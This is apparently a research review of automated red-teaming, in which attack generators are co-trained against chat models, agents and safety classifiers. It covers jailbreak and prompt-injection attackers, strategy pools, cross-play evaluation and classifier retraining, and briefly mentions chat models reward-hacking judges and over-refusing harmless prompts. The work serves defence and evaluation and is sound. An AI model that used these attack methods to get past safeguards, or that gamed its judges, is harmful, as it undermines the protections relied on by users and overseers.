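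Kwon and colleagues instead use the reference model as a filter. They average the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in each attack and set the reward to zero if the average is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the reference model doesn't affect the reward. In their tests, multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability, which acts like a KL penalty, gave 14 or 20 distinct successful attacks, depending on the training loss. The filter gave 67 or 108. They accept that a KL penalty can help stability and diversity in ordinary reinforcement learning, and object mainly to using it in their own method, which aims for a different distribution.

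A filter seems the better choice for a generator too, because it removes meaningless text, which has no true label, without limiting the generator to familiar attacks. But it could miss text that repeats a word over and over, because language models often give the word high probability once the repetition has begun. It could also reject unusual spellings that real users try and that a classifier should learn to recognise.

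### Novelty rewards and sampling in proportion to reward

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. Each attacker wrote 1,024 attacks, and the researchers grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity to count distinct attacks. They averaged the results over three trials.

| Attacker | Attacks that succeed | Distinct successful attacks |
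|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples, no training | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The novelty reward cut the success rate by more than half and did not clearly increase variety. The untrained attacker produced more varied successes than either version of PPO, with about 26 successes that fell into 21 groups. The group counts depend on how similar two attacks must be to share a group, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

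Novelty rewards often work poorly because the attacker can earn them with little effort. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains prompt-injection attackers against agents, found that the attacker could satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. But in Zheng and colleagues' two-player game, rewarding the attacker for variety produced a noticeably more robust chat model.

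Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the generator to write the attacks with the highest reward. Training it as a generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead teaches it to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a pure reward maximiser would write only the first, while a perfect GFlowNet would write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time.

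The standard loss for an attack v is

( log Z + log π(v) − log R(v) )²

It is zero when π(v) = R(v)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Nobody can compute that sum, so the model has to learn an estimate, and a bad estimate makes training unstable. Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing two attacks at a time:

( log[π(v₁)/π(v₂)] − log[R(v₁)/R(v₂)] )²

If v₁ has twice the reward of v₂, this loss is zero when the attacker writes v₁ twice as often as v₂. Training also leaves out pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise.

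In separate tests with the standard loss, replacing the KL-like term with the fluency filter raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and then ignoring close pairs raised it to 121. The fluency filter therefore contributed about as much as the change in the loss.

A GFlowNet's attacks are only as diverse as the target distribution it is trained to match. Yun and colleagues set the target to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), the same distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. With β at 0.1, an attack with a reward of 0.9 would be about 400 times as likely as an equally natural one with a reward of 0.3. With Kwon and colleagues' target, it would be three times as likely. Any such target would also lead a generator to produce label flips, in proportion to the rewards they earn.

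### Retraining the opponent so that old attacks stop paying

Yun and colleagues found that even GFlowNets concentrate on attacks that are easy to find. Their method, Active Attacks, removes the reward for those attacks by training the chat model, at regular intervals, to refuse every successful attack collected so far. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, clear its memory of past attacks and start again. They train the final chat model on the pooled attacks from all rounds.

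The new method covered a much wider range of attacks than an ordinary GFlowNet. Its attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a chat model trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, while the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against a chat model trained on the new method's. Diversity stopped increasing after about five rounds, and the extra training of the chat model added only 6% to the running time. All the test attacks came from trained attackers, so the comparison doesn't show how well either chat model would resist attacks written by people.

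This success seems to conflict with Tava's finding that updating the chat model only delays narrowing. Three differences might explain this. Tava never reset the attacker, so it carried what it had learned from one round to the next. Tava's short updates also left many old attacks working, while Yun and colleagues trained the chat model specifically to stop them. Finally, Tava measured the variety of each attacker's current output, whereas Active Attacks pools the output of several attackers, so the pool could be broad even if each attacker was narrow.

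The loop for safety classifiers already includes most of this method, because the developer retrains the classifier in every round. The developer would also need to reset the generator each round and keep the variants from earlier rounds. Replacing those variants, as CHILLGuard does, could lose the benefit of using several different generators.

### Rewarding new strategies

If an attacker can earn a novelty reward by rewording old attacks, the obvious response is to reward new strategies instead. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests this after finding that token-level changes did not restore variety. *PIPETTE* keeps a dictionary of known strategies, updates it during training, and rewards attacks that use strategies not in it.

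Song and colleagues tested a reward of this type on an attacker that spreads each harmful request over a conversation. They trained the attacker with GRPO and used a language model to label the strategies in every turn. For an attack that uses only one strategy, the reward is −log s, where s is that strategy's average share among the effective attacks in the group. If one strategy has a share of 80% and another 10%, an attack using the common one gets 0.22 and one using the rare one gets 2.30. Another reward discourages repeated characters, settings and formats within a strategy. It uses embedding distance, measured after removing the part of each embedding that identifies the harmful request.

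Attacks earn these bonuses only if they are effective enough. In a test on 30 requests with five attacks each, removing this condition raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered the success rate from 67% to 41%.

Song and colleagues compared their attacker mainly with SEMA, which was trained for effectiveness alone. On the AdvBench set of harmful requests, both attackers succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than 97% of requests, and Song and colleagues' attacker had about twice the diversity score. That score resembles one of the rewards used to train it, so some increase was expected. A better test counted how many strategies each attacker used from a separate list of 397. For the same number of successful attacks, Song and colleagues' attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA against three leading chat models.

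Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a reward can widen the generator's range of strategies without making its attacks much less effective. Their method needs a fixed list of strategies during training, and its calls to a language model cost about $24 per run. They did not train a chat model or a classifier on the attacks, so they did not test whether the attacks improve a defence.

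A diversity bonus could increase label flips, because the generator can easily make a variant unlike the others by changing the request itself, which can turn a harmful query into a harmless one. To prevent this, the developer would need to restrict the bonus to variants whose intended label has passed a separate check.

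## Co-adaptation of the generator and the classifier

Co-adaptation happens when two models that train together become tuned to each other, so results between them do not carry over to outside opponents. For example, a classifier can become very good at catching its own generator's queries while barely improving on queries from other sources. Co-adaptation differs from narrowing, which can happen even against a frozen opponent. A generator can keep its variety and still co-adapt if all its attacks exploit weaknesses peculiar to one classifier.

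Co-adaptation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples from the same source. A developer can detect overfitting by holding back some of the generator's queries as a test set. That test would not detect co-adaptation, because the held-back queries come from the same generator and share the same patterns as the training queries.

### Quirks, cycles and one-sided wins

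The two models can learn each other's quirks. Suppose the generator happens to begin most of its harmful queries politely. The classifier can lower its loss by flagging politeness, the generator then learns to be blunt, and both have trained for a round on a feature unrelated to harm. Having the generator write harmless queries too, as DuoGuard does, guards against this. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge et al., 2026) uses the same precaution with attackers that hide security flaws in code changes, having them also write changes without such flaws.

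The generator and classifier can also cycle. A classifier that retrains on the newest attacks may stop detecting older ones, and the generator then returns to them. Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier cycled this way forever. Deng and colleagues' convergence theorem rules out cycling only for a generator that stays very close to its reference model.

Finally, one model can get so far ahead that the other stops learning. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens to the generator once the classifier catches every variant. The classifier then looks excellent only because the generator has stopped learning. The opposite case, in which the generator's queries always get past the classifier, is less of a problem in this loop because the classifier learns from labels, not rewards.

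### A cycle with three kinds of attack

The table below gives hypothetical success rates for three kinds of attack against three versions of a classifier, each retrained only on the newest attacks.

| Kind of attack | Version A, retrained on fictional scenes | Version B, retrained on indirect wording | Version C, retrained on technical jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenes | 10% | 40% | 70% |
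| Indirect wording | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Technical jargon | 40% | 70% | 10% |

The generator does best against version A of the classifier by using indirect wording. The developer retrains the classifier on indirect wording and gets version B, so the generator switches to jargon. Retraining on jargon gives version C, but fictional scenes work best against that version, and retraining on those leads back to version A.

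In every round, the developer sees attack success fall from 70% to 10% after retraining. But the classifier is no better overall, since every version misses 40% of attacks on average over the three kinds, and 70% of the kind it detects worst.

Keeping old queries in the training data would probably break this cycle. DuoGuard does this, but CHILLGuard does not. However, the classifier may memorise saved queries, whereas a saved copy of the generator can write new examples of an old attack.

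### How to read a cross-play table

A cross-play table shows how every saved version of the generator performs against every saved version of the classifier. If both models are improving, newer generators succeed more often against every classifier, and newer classifiers catch more attacks from every generator. If the models are cycling, an old attack starts to work again on a newer classifier, as fictional scenes do in the top row above. If the classifier has won decisively, its newest version catches nearly everything, and the latest generators do no better than earlier ones against older classifiers.

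Quirks are harder to spot. The table shows a temporary quirk, because the classifier catches the generator it trained against but misses earlier and later ones. A quirk that lasts for the whole run affects every cell, so the developer needs outside opponents to find it, such as a generator from a separate run or attacks written by people.

The attack success rate between current opponents covers only part of this table, and it can overstate or understate progress. Pahwa and colleagues note that a defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so they measure progress against past opponents and an outside attacker.

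*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a tool-using agent together with GRPO, and both improved a great deal. The untrained attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time against the untrained agent. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against that same agent, but only 49.8% of the time against the final agent. Later attackers did better against every version of the agent, and later agents resisted every attacker better. These tests used 100 seeds held out from training.

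Wen and colleagues ran MAGIC's saved attackers and chat models against each other on 320 HarmBench prompts. The attacker improved early on, but better attacks then became harder to find, and they conclude that the game reached an equilibrium. But an attacker that had got stuck would produce the same pattern. Training a fresh attacker against the final chat model would help to distinguish these two explanations.

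### FORK's cross-play table

*FORK* (November 2026) uses a language model as its guardrail, which checks each action an agent proposes against written rules. An update revises the rules and leaves the model's weights alone, and the attacker improves its own written tactics in the same way. After four updates on each side, *FORK* tested them in cross-play, giving every attacker five tries at each task against every guardrail.

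| Guardrail | Average attack success | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 51.0% | third |
| After one update | 36.5% | third |
| After two updates | 32.7% | third |
| After three updates | 32.7–37.5% | second |
| After four updates | 32.7–37.5% | fourth |

Each new attacker recovered some of the lost success rate against the guardrail it faced, but there were only 65 tasks, so the three gains amount to about one, three and one extra successes.

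The results also hint at cycling. The second attacker succeeded on 31.2% of tasks against the twice-updated guardrail. It was the strongest attacker against the next guardrail, so its success rate there must have been at least the fourth attacker's 39.1%. That is about five more tasks, which suggests that the third guardrail update reopened an old weakness. The developers deployed the twice-updated guardrail, which had the lowest average and worst-case attack success rates.

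All these figures come from the training tasks. A classifier that changes its weights may also forget more easily than a guardrail that edits a list of rules.

### Helping the weaker side

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026) calls its method AdvGRPO and uses three measures to keep an attacker and a chat model learning together. The attacker trains alone before the chat model starts. The two then take turns, with one model frozen for ten steps while the other learns. Each kind of reward is also normalised separately within a group. The researchers removed one measure at a time and trained each version three times, with these attack success rates (mean and standard deviation):

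| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
| No separate normalisation | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| No earlier training for the attacker | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |

Every removal of a measure made the chat model easier to attack on average, but results varied so much between runs that the contribution of any one measure is uncertain. Training the attacker first has the most plausible justification, because without it the chat model's rewards on harmful requests hardly vary.

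In MAGIC, by contrast, Wen and colleagues got a chat model that resisted more attacks when they used an untrained model as the initial attacker. Only 8.0% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it answered only 87.6% of the harmless prompts in the same collection, compared with 96.8% for the full method. A capable attacker may therefore do more to help the chat model tell harmful requests from harmless ones than to lower attack success.

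AdvGRPO takes two further precautions against reward hacking by the chat model. It includes harmless requests in training, so the model can't earn a high reward by refusing everything. It also gives no reward when the model answers an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because the judge could mistakenly give such an answer a high score.

The resulting chat model resisted some attacks much better than others. On WildGuard's test set, attack success fell from 23.7% to 2.0%. On the DAN jailbreaks, which are unlike the attacks it trained on, success fell by only about a third. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced success on WildJailbreak by a further third, to 21.2%, but on DAN only from 25.7% to 24.0%. Training with the larger attacker also made the chat model refuse more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

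The paper suggests that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain the weakness on DAN. Quirks shared by the two models could also contribute, and the published results can't separate these explanations. The attackers that succeeded against unfamiliar models had been trained without co-training, against a fixed GPT-4.1, so their success is weak evidence about co-adaptation. A better test would use the chat model from one co-training run and the attacker from another. If the chat model resisted that attacker as well as it resisted its own, narrow coverage would be the more likely cause.

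### Training against past opponents

Keeping old opponents in the training mix is the obvious remedy for cycling. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a tool-using agent against an attacker that hides instructions in the text the agent's tools return. The current agent and attacker face each other in 40% of the attacked episodes. In another 25%, the current agent faces an earlier version of the attacker, and in another 25%, the current attacker faces an earlier version of the agent. The remaining 10% use fixed attack templates.

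The researchers compared versions with and without saved opponents, using one training run for each:

| Who faces saved opponents | Attack success against the trained agent | Trained attacker's success against the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.48% | 57.40% |
| The agent | 27.97% | 58.20% |
| The attacker | 27.55% | 63.10% |
| Both | 26.37% | 65.65% |

Training both sides against saved versions of their opponents prevented 25 successful attacks out of 1,187 cases, a small benefit that could be chance variation between training runs. The effect on the attacker was larger, possibly because facing several versions of the agent made it less likely to rely on the quirks of the latest one.

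Most of the agent's final robustness came from a later stage, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the saved attackers against stronger models, kept the cases in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the agent to imitate them. Attack success fell from 25.78% to 0.22%. The saved attackers also contributed to this result, since imitating an equal number of demonstrations collected under fixed attacks left attack success at 9.01%.

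However, the attacker in these tests came from the same co-training run. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks on another benchmark, AgentLAB, the imitation stage lowered the attack success rate only from 15.8% to 14.1%. This looks like co-adaptation, but AgentLAB's different goals and longer attacks could also explain the small drop. On InjecAgent, a set of fixed injections from outside the training data, the same stage lowered the rate from 17.35% to 1.97% in the harder setting. The agent had therefore learned some general resistance to injections, though much less than the drop to 0.22% suggests.

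Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished agent and continued training a saved attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never rose above 0.59%. This is encouraging, but the attacker started at 0.36%, so it had very few successes to learn from. An attacker that began with an entirely different strategy would be a harder test.

Pahwa and colleagues train four attackers and four defenders simultaneously and score each attack against all the defenders. Every 50 rounds, they replace the weakest model on each side with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. They applied the same method to a guard model that faces rewritten harmful prompts, one of the few cases in which the opponent is a classifier. This training cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard. WildGuard was trained on a fixed dataset, so this comparison does not show how much the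 extra opponents contributed.

### Choosing opponents by solving the game

A developer with many saved opponents has to decide how often to use each one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, compute these frequencies from the cross-play table. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) explains that PSRO treats the table as a small game in which each player chooses among its saved versions. The method solves this game to find each side's best mixture of versions. Each side then trains a new version against the other's mixture, the developer adds both to the table, and the process repeats.

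Take the invented cycle after two rounds, when the developer has generators that write fictional scenes and indirect wording, and classifier versions A and B. If the generator side uses fictional scenes two thirds of the time and indirect wording one third, attack success is 30% against either version:

Version A: 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70% = 30%

Version B: 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10% = 30%

No other mixture guarantees more, so the next classifier trains on twice as many fictional scenes as indirect queries. Ordinary retraining on the newest attacks would leave out fictional scenes. For the classifier, the solution uses version A a third of the time and version B the rest. A new generator that discovered jargon would succeed 60% of the time against this mixture, so training would strongly favor jargon.

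If the newest opponent is best against everything, the method puts all the weight on it, and training is the same as if the developer had ignored the others. Wang and colleagues' attackers and agents followed this pattern. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which has language models write programs that play repeated rock-paper-scissors, suggests that the weight often concentrates on the newest strategy. A new program may then overfit to that one opponent and do badly against the others. *FORK* chooses its opponents by the same kind of calculation but gives every saved version a small extra share.

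FORK's guardrail let through more attacks without this choice of opponents. On 474 scenarios outside its training tasks, attack success was 31.1% with the full method, 36.2% when each side trained only against the newest opponent, and 35.8% when the attacker never learned. In these results, a learning attacker helped only when the guardrail also trained against older attackers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

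Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against the same guardrail with a fixed refusal message and no learned rules. The benefit of training was that the agent completed 68.4% of its legitimate tasks under attack instead of 58.6%.

Keeping a record of old attacks is not enough if they are never tried again. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree search in place of a trained attacker. The search keeps its statistics from round to round but spends less effort on attacks that the agent has learned to reject, so it could be slow to detect that a later update has made the agent vulnerable to one of them again.

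### Weighting tasks by how much the opponent can learn

An attacker earns most from tasks that its opponent always fails, but an opponent that learns by GRPO gets nothing from them. Wang and colleagues address this mismatch in AgentSafeEvo. Their agent tries each of the attacker's tasks several times and earns between −2 and +2 for safety and usefulness. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average. They then multiply both sides' advantages for task i by

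wᵢ = 1 + λ · (σᵢ − σ̄) / max|σⱼ − σ̄|

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on that task, σ̄ is the average of σᵢ over all tasks from the same seed, and the maximum is taken over those same tasks. The constant λ sets how far a weight can move from 1. The table shows the calculation for four invented tasks with λ = 0.5. The agent tries each task four times and earns either −2 or +2 on each attempt.

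| Agent's successes | Attacker's reward | σ | Weight | Attacker's advantage | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | +2 | 0 | 0.56 | +1.18 | +0.67 |
| 1 of 4 | +1 | 1.73 | 1.37 | +0.51 | +0.70 |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 4 of 4 | −2 | 0 | 0.56 | −1.52 | −0.86 |

After weighting, the attacker gains slightly more from a task that the agent sometimes completes than from one it always fails. The agent could learn most from the task it completes half the time, but the weighting discourages that task more strongly because it applies a larger weight to the attacker's negative advantage.

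Updating the attacker during training improved safety more than the weighting did. On Agent-SafetyBench, attack success was 31.0% after training against a fixed attacker, 22.9% when the attacker also learned, and 17.8% when both sides also used the weights. Applying the weights to only one side made the agent safer still, but less useful. Attack success fell to 14.1% when only the attacker used them and 15.5% when only the agent did, but those agents completed only 29.1% and 34.3% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a test of planning, compared with 43.7% when both sides used the weights.

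The formula would not work unchanged against a safety classifier. A classifier gives the same query the same score every time, so σ would always be zero. It also learns from labelled examples, so a query that it always gets wrong is useful if the label is correct. To steer the generator away from unproductive seeds, a developer could instead measure how much several saved classifiers disagree about each seed's variants, although borderline queries would also score highly on that measure.

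## Performance on unseen attacks and harmless queries

Since co-adaptation can inflate a classifier's results against its own generator, a fair test needs:

- attacks from families that were absent from training, not just new examples of familiar ones
- a new generator, trained against the finished classifier while the classifier's weights stay frozen
- harmless queries that look dangerous, because a classifier can do well on every attack by flagging too much
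- a threshold that the developer fixes before the test
- a comparison classifier that had the same amount of data and computation but no adapting opponent.

*DARWIN* comes closest to this among the classifier studies, but it has no newly trained opponent.

### Held-out datasets and fixed thresholds

Testing a classifier on a random sample from its training sources can make it look much better than it is. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets to detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training and used as the test set. The share of pairs in which the probes ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

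Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can often predict a prompt's label by recognising its source. A separate model identified the source 96.6% of the time. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap. A generator's output is in effect another dataset with only one label.

Classifiers also differ in how much accuracy they lose on newly written prompts. In Young's comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier was about 41 points less accurate on these than on public prompts, while one of IBM's Granite classifiers was only 6.5 points less accurate.

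A classifier's performance on unseen attacks and harmless queries depends as much on its threshold as on its training data. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors so that each gave 1% false alarms on one public dataset. At those thresholds, the detectors missed 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. They also flagged 13% to 46% of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

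Biswas then used a general language model as a detector. On injections that redirect a model's task without adding harmful content, the detector had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks. It ranked attacks above harmless texts fairly well, but most of the attacks scored below the threshold. A developer who looked only at AUC, or who reset the threshold for every test set, would not have noticed this problem.

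Biswas also stresses that the three detectors gave near-zero scores to the attacks they missed. This is almost guaranteed, because a missed attack has to score below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028.

When a test covers a classifier and a chat model together, the evaluator should count their refusals separately. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) did this for WildGuard in front of two open models. When WildGuard read the disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and the chat models refused another 34 to 44. When the test software gave it the plain request behind each disguise, it blocked 98. No deployed classifier has access to that plain request, so the second figure does not measure protection. Scoring a classifier trained in a loop on the seeds instead of the generated queries would be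 the same mistake.

### How DARWIN retrains its classifier

*DARWIN* trains its classifier against an adversary that improves by expanding a pool of strategies rather than by gradient updates. The strategies are reusable ways of disguising a request, and a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed weights applies them. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200. New ones come from public sources, from combining or altering old ones, and from analysing failed attempts. A candidate enters the pool only if it differs enough from the existing strategies and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small chat model.

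The adversary also learns which strategy to add when the previous one has failed. It stores a preference T(i, j) for trying strategy j after strategy i, and updates it by

T(i, j) ← T(i, j) + α · [ r + γ · max T(j, k) − T(i, j) ]

Here r is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the maximum is over every strategy k that could follow j. α is 0.1 and γ is 0.5. The adversary then rescales the preferences for strategies that could follow i so that they add up to 1.

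With 200 strategies, each preference starts at 0.005. One success raises it to about 0.105, or 0.095 after rescaling, so the adversary becomes 19 times as likely to repeat that step. GRPO's clipping is meant to prevent jumps this large in a generator. The risk is smaller here because the other strategies stay in the pool unchanged, whereas a generator can lose strategies as its range of outputs narrows.

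The classifier starts as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds. The adversary gets up to 20 attempts to disguise each query, and if they all fail, the last one still goes into the training data. The loss for each example is the classifier's loss on the disguised query plus its loss on the original, so the classifier also keeps training on undisguised queries.

The classifier receives only 500 disguised harmful queries over the whole run, at 25 per round, far fewer than DuoGuard's two million seeds.

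### Recall against matched alternatives

*DARWIN* compares the full method with four alternatives that had the same budget and number of training examples. DuoGuard and Apple's study lack this kind of control. The table gives average recall over nine sets of harmful queries.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before further training | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset written by the final adversary | 89.6% |
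| Fresh queries from an adversary fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Fresh queries from an adversary fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the current classifier | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

The fixed dataset accounts for almost half of the 10.3-point gain. Using the same 200 strategies to write fresh queries against the current classifier adds 2.9 points, and the full method adds another 2.5. A growing pool without feedback does slightly worse than the finished pool used from the start, so growth alone does not seem to help. Feedback from the classifier is a better explanation, though *DARWIN* lists only one random seed and differences this small could be due to chance.

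Even the gain from the fixed dataset may come partly from training on plain queries, which make up half the examples in each round. There is no comparison with a classifier trained on plain queries alone.

S-Eval also has a large effect on the average. Recall on it rose from 52% to 90%, about two fifths of the total gain across the nine test sets. The average gain on the other eight was 6.8 points.

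The comparison of training methods covers only recall. A method that made the classifier flag slightly more queries of every kind would raise recall without improving its recognition of attacks, so the 2.5-point difference could come as much from extra flagging as from better recognition. Several of the nine test sets, including WildGuard's, also contain harmless queries written in the same style as the harmful ones. False alarm rates on those queries would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

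### Held-out attack families

To test the classifier on unfamiliar attacks, *DARWIN* set aside whole families of strategies, defined by how they work rather than how they are worded. It used none of them to build the pool or train the classifier. The researchers applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also absent from training, and removed any result that had lost the original intent.

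These attacks had a success rate of 54% against the classifier saved when the pool had 50 strategies and 26% against the one saved at 200. The version without feedback ended at 38%. A version whose pool stayed at 50 strategies ended at 49%, so more training on the same strategies helped little against new families.

This is the best evidence so far that a classifier can learn something general from an adapting opponent. But the test leaves out the adversary fixed at 200 strategies, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from adaptation and how much from having four times as many strategies. The attacks' 26% success rate is still high, given that every classifier faced the same attacks and nobody adjusted them to get past the final one.

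### Disguised harmless queries and the trade-off with recall

The harmless training queries come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse. To make the classifier flag them, the adversary disguises them with the same strategies it uses on harmful queries. An elaborate format therefore doesn't indicate whether a query is harmful.

*DARWIN* tested this by first removing the disguises from the harmless queries, and then removing the harmless queries from training. The table shows how many harmless queries the classifier let through. PIQA contains everyday practical questions, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

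| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless queries left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless part | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The fall on PIQA is more alarming because those questions don't look dangerous. A classifier trained only on harmful examples can reach a low loss by flagging everything, and this one had partly learned to do that.

Recall on harmful queries rose in both ablations. *DARWIN* suggests this may be due to conservative filtering rather than better recognition of intent, which seems right. In practice, the higher recall would not be worth the extra false alarms. Suppose one query in a hundred is harmful and the harmless ones are like PIQA's. Among 10,000 queries, leaving the harmless training examples undisguised would raise false alarms from about 119 to 1,832. The full method already catches about 95 of the 100 harmful queries,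 so even perfect recall would catch only about five more.

The classifier trained with the full method still flags a fifth of the harmless queries in JBB-Benign. That is better than the 41% flagged by YuFeng-XGuard, the competing classifier with the highest recall, but *DARWIN*'s classifier had trained on thousands of harmless queries chosen because they looked suspicious.

A classifier trained on far fewer harmless examples shows the other side of the trade-off. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You et al., 2026) trained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis of each prompt before its verdict. The training used 1,000 examples, 773 of them harmful, and no adapting opponent. On the adversarial part of WildGuard's test set, recall rose from 51% to 92%. The false-alarm rate there, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose from about 7% to 28%. The classifier caught roughly 140 more harmful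 prompts and flagged nearly 100 more harmless ones. It typically flagged the harmless ones because they used role-play or mentioned security.

Lin, You and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a missed attack does more damage than an unnecessary refusal. This is reasonable for the most serious harms, but harmful prompts make up about 44% of their test set and a far smaller share of ordinary traffic.

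Researchers are also starting to rewrite harmless seeds when training models that defend themselves without a separate classifier. *DACE* (2026) instructs its attacker to make some harmless prompts resemble jailbreaks while keeping them harmless, so that training can correct needless refusals. As with other such rewriting, some prompts may become harmful but keep their harmless label.

### New attackers against a finished defence

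High recall on a fixed set of harmful queries gives little assurance that a classifier will stop an attacker who keeps trying. Qwen3Guard flags 98.2% of the HarmBench queries in *DARWIN* as written, but *DARWIN*'s adversary got 99.7% of such requests past it when allowed up to 60 attempts per request.

The more demanding test is to train a new attacker against the finished defence. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) did this for chat models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They compared two ways of teaching a model to ignore instructions hidden in its input. One trains the model to give the same output with and without the hidden instruction, and the other trains it to keep the same internal activations. They then used GRPO to train a separate attacker against each defended model.

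The newly trained attackers reversed one of the rankings. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on outputs was the better defence against fixed attacks, letting through 4.4% on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for training on activations. Against the newly trained attackers, training on outputs let through 57.4%, compared with 37.0% for training on activations. On a small Gemma model, both defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but neither withstood a trained attacker.

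*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) found a similar gap for a small safety classifier. Training cut the success rate of held-out attack families from 75% to at most 1.6%, but a search guided by the classifier's score still got past it on 47 of 50 items.

A classifier can do well on held-out attack families and still have weaknesses that a newly trained attacker can find, because held-out families only test whether it generalises to attacks that someone has already thought of. Testing on them is therefore not a substitute for training a new attacker.

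A new attacker's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because an attacker with no early successes may never have started to learn. Shah and colleagues could check for this because the same procedure broke the undefended models almost every time. The developer of a safety classifier could first train the generator against the version trained only on seed data, then continue against the finished version. The developer should also check the successful queries for label flips.

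Neither *DARWIN* nor Apple's study includes such a test. *DARWIN* lets its saved adversaries adapt to each saved classifier, but the adversaries and classifiers come from the same run, so the adversaries may not find some of the attacks that the classifiers miss.

### Updating a guardrail on live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, retrains its guardrail on failures from customers' traffic, without a learned attacker. When staff confirm a new kind of attack or harm, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless, and other models check the labels. For a new category of harm, all the harmless examples concern the same subject as the harmful ones, so the classifier can't separate the two by topic. For gambling, the harmless examples might discuss addiction or discourage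 betting.

The developers then retrain a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier from its original weights on all the data collected so far. They deploy it if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on earlier threats has fallen by no more than five points. If it narrowly misses these thresholds, they train the classifier itself with GRPO. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats this way, in 16 to 24 hours each instead of the 40 to 90 hours that manual work took. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

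Ming and colleagues also tested each version on threats it had not yet trained on, which shows how far training on one threat helps with the next. These are F1 scores:

| Threat | Original classifier | Last version before training on it | First version after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
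| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats improved performance by only 3 to 11 points, while training on the threat itself added 11 to 74. This favors a generator that produces many kinds of attack, because a classifier seems to gain much more from a few examples of a new kind than from many rounds on other kinds. The large gains also depend on someone having noticed the threat, a step the generator is supposed to automate.

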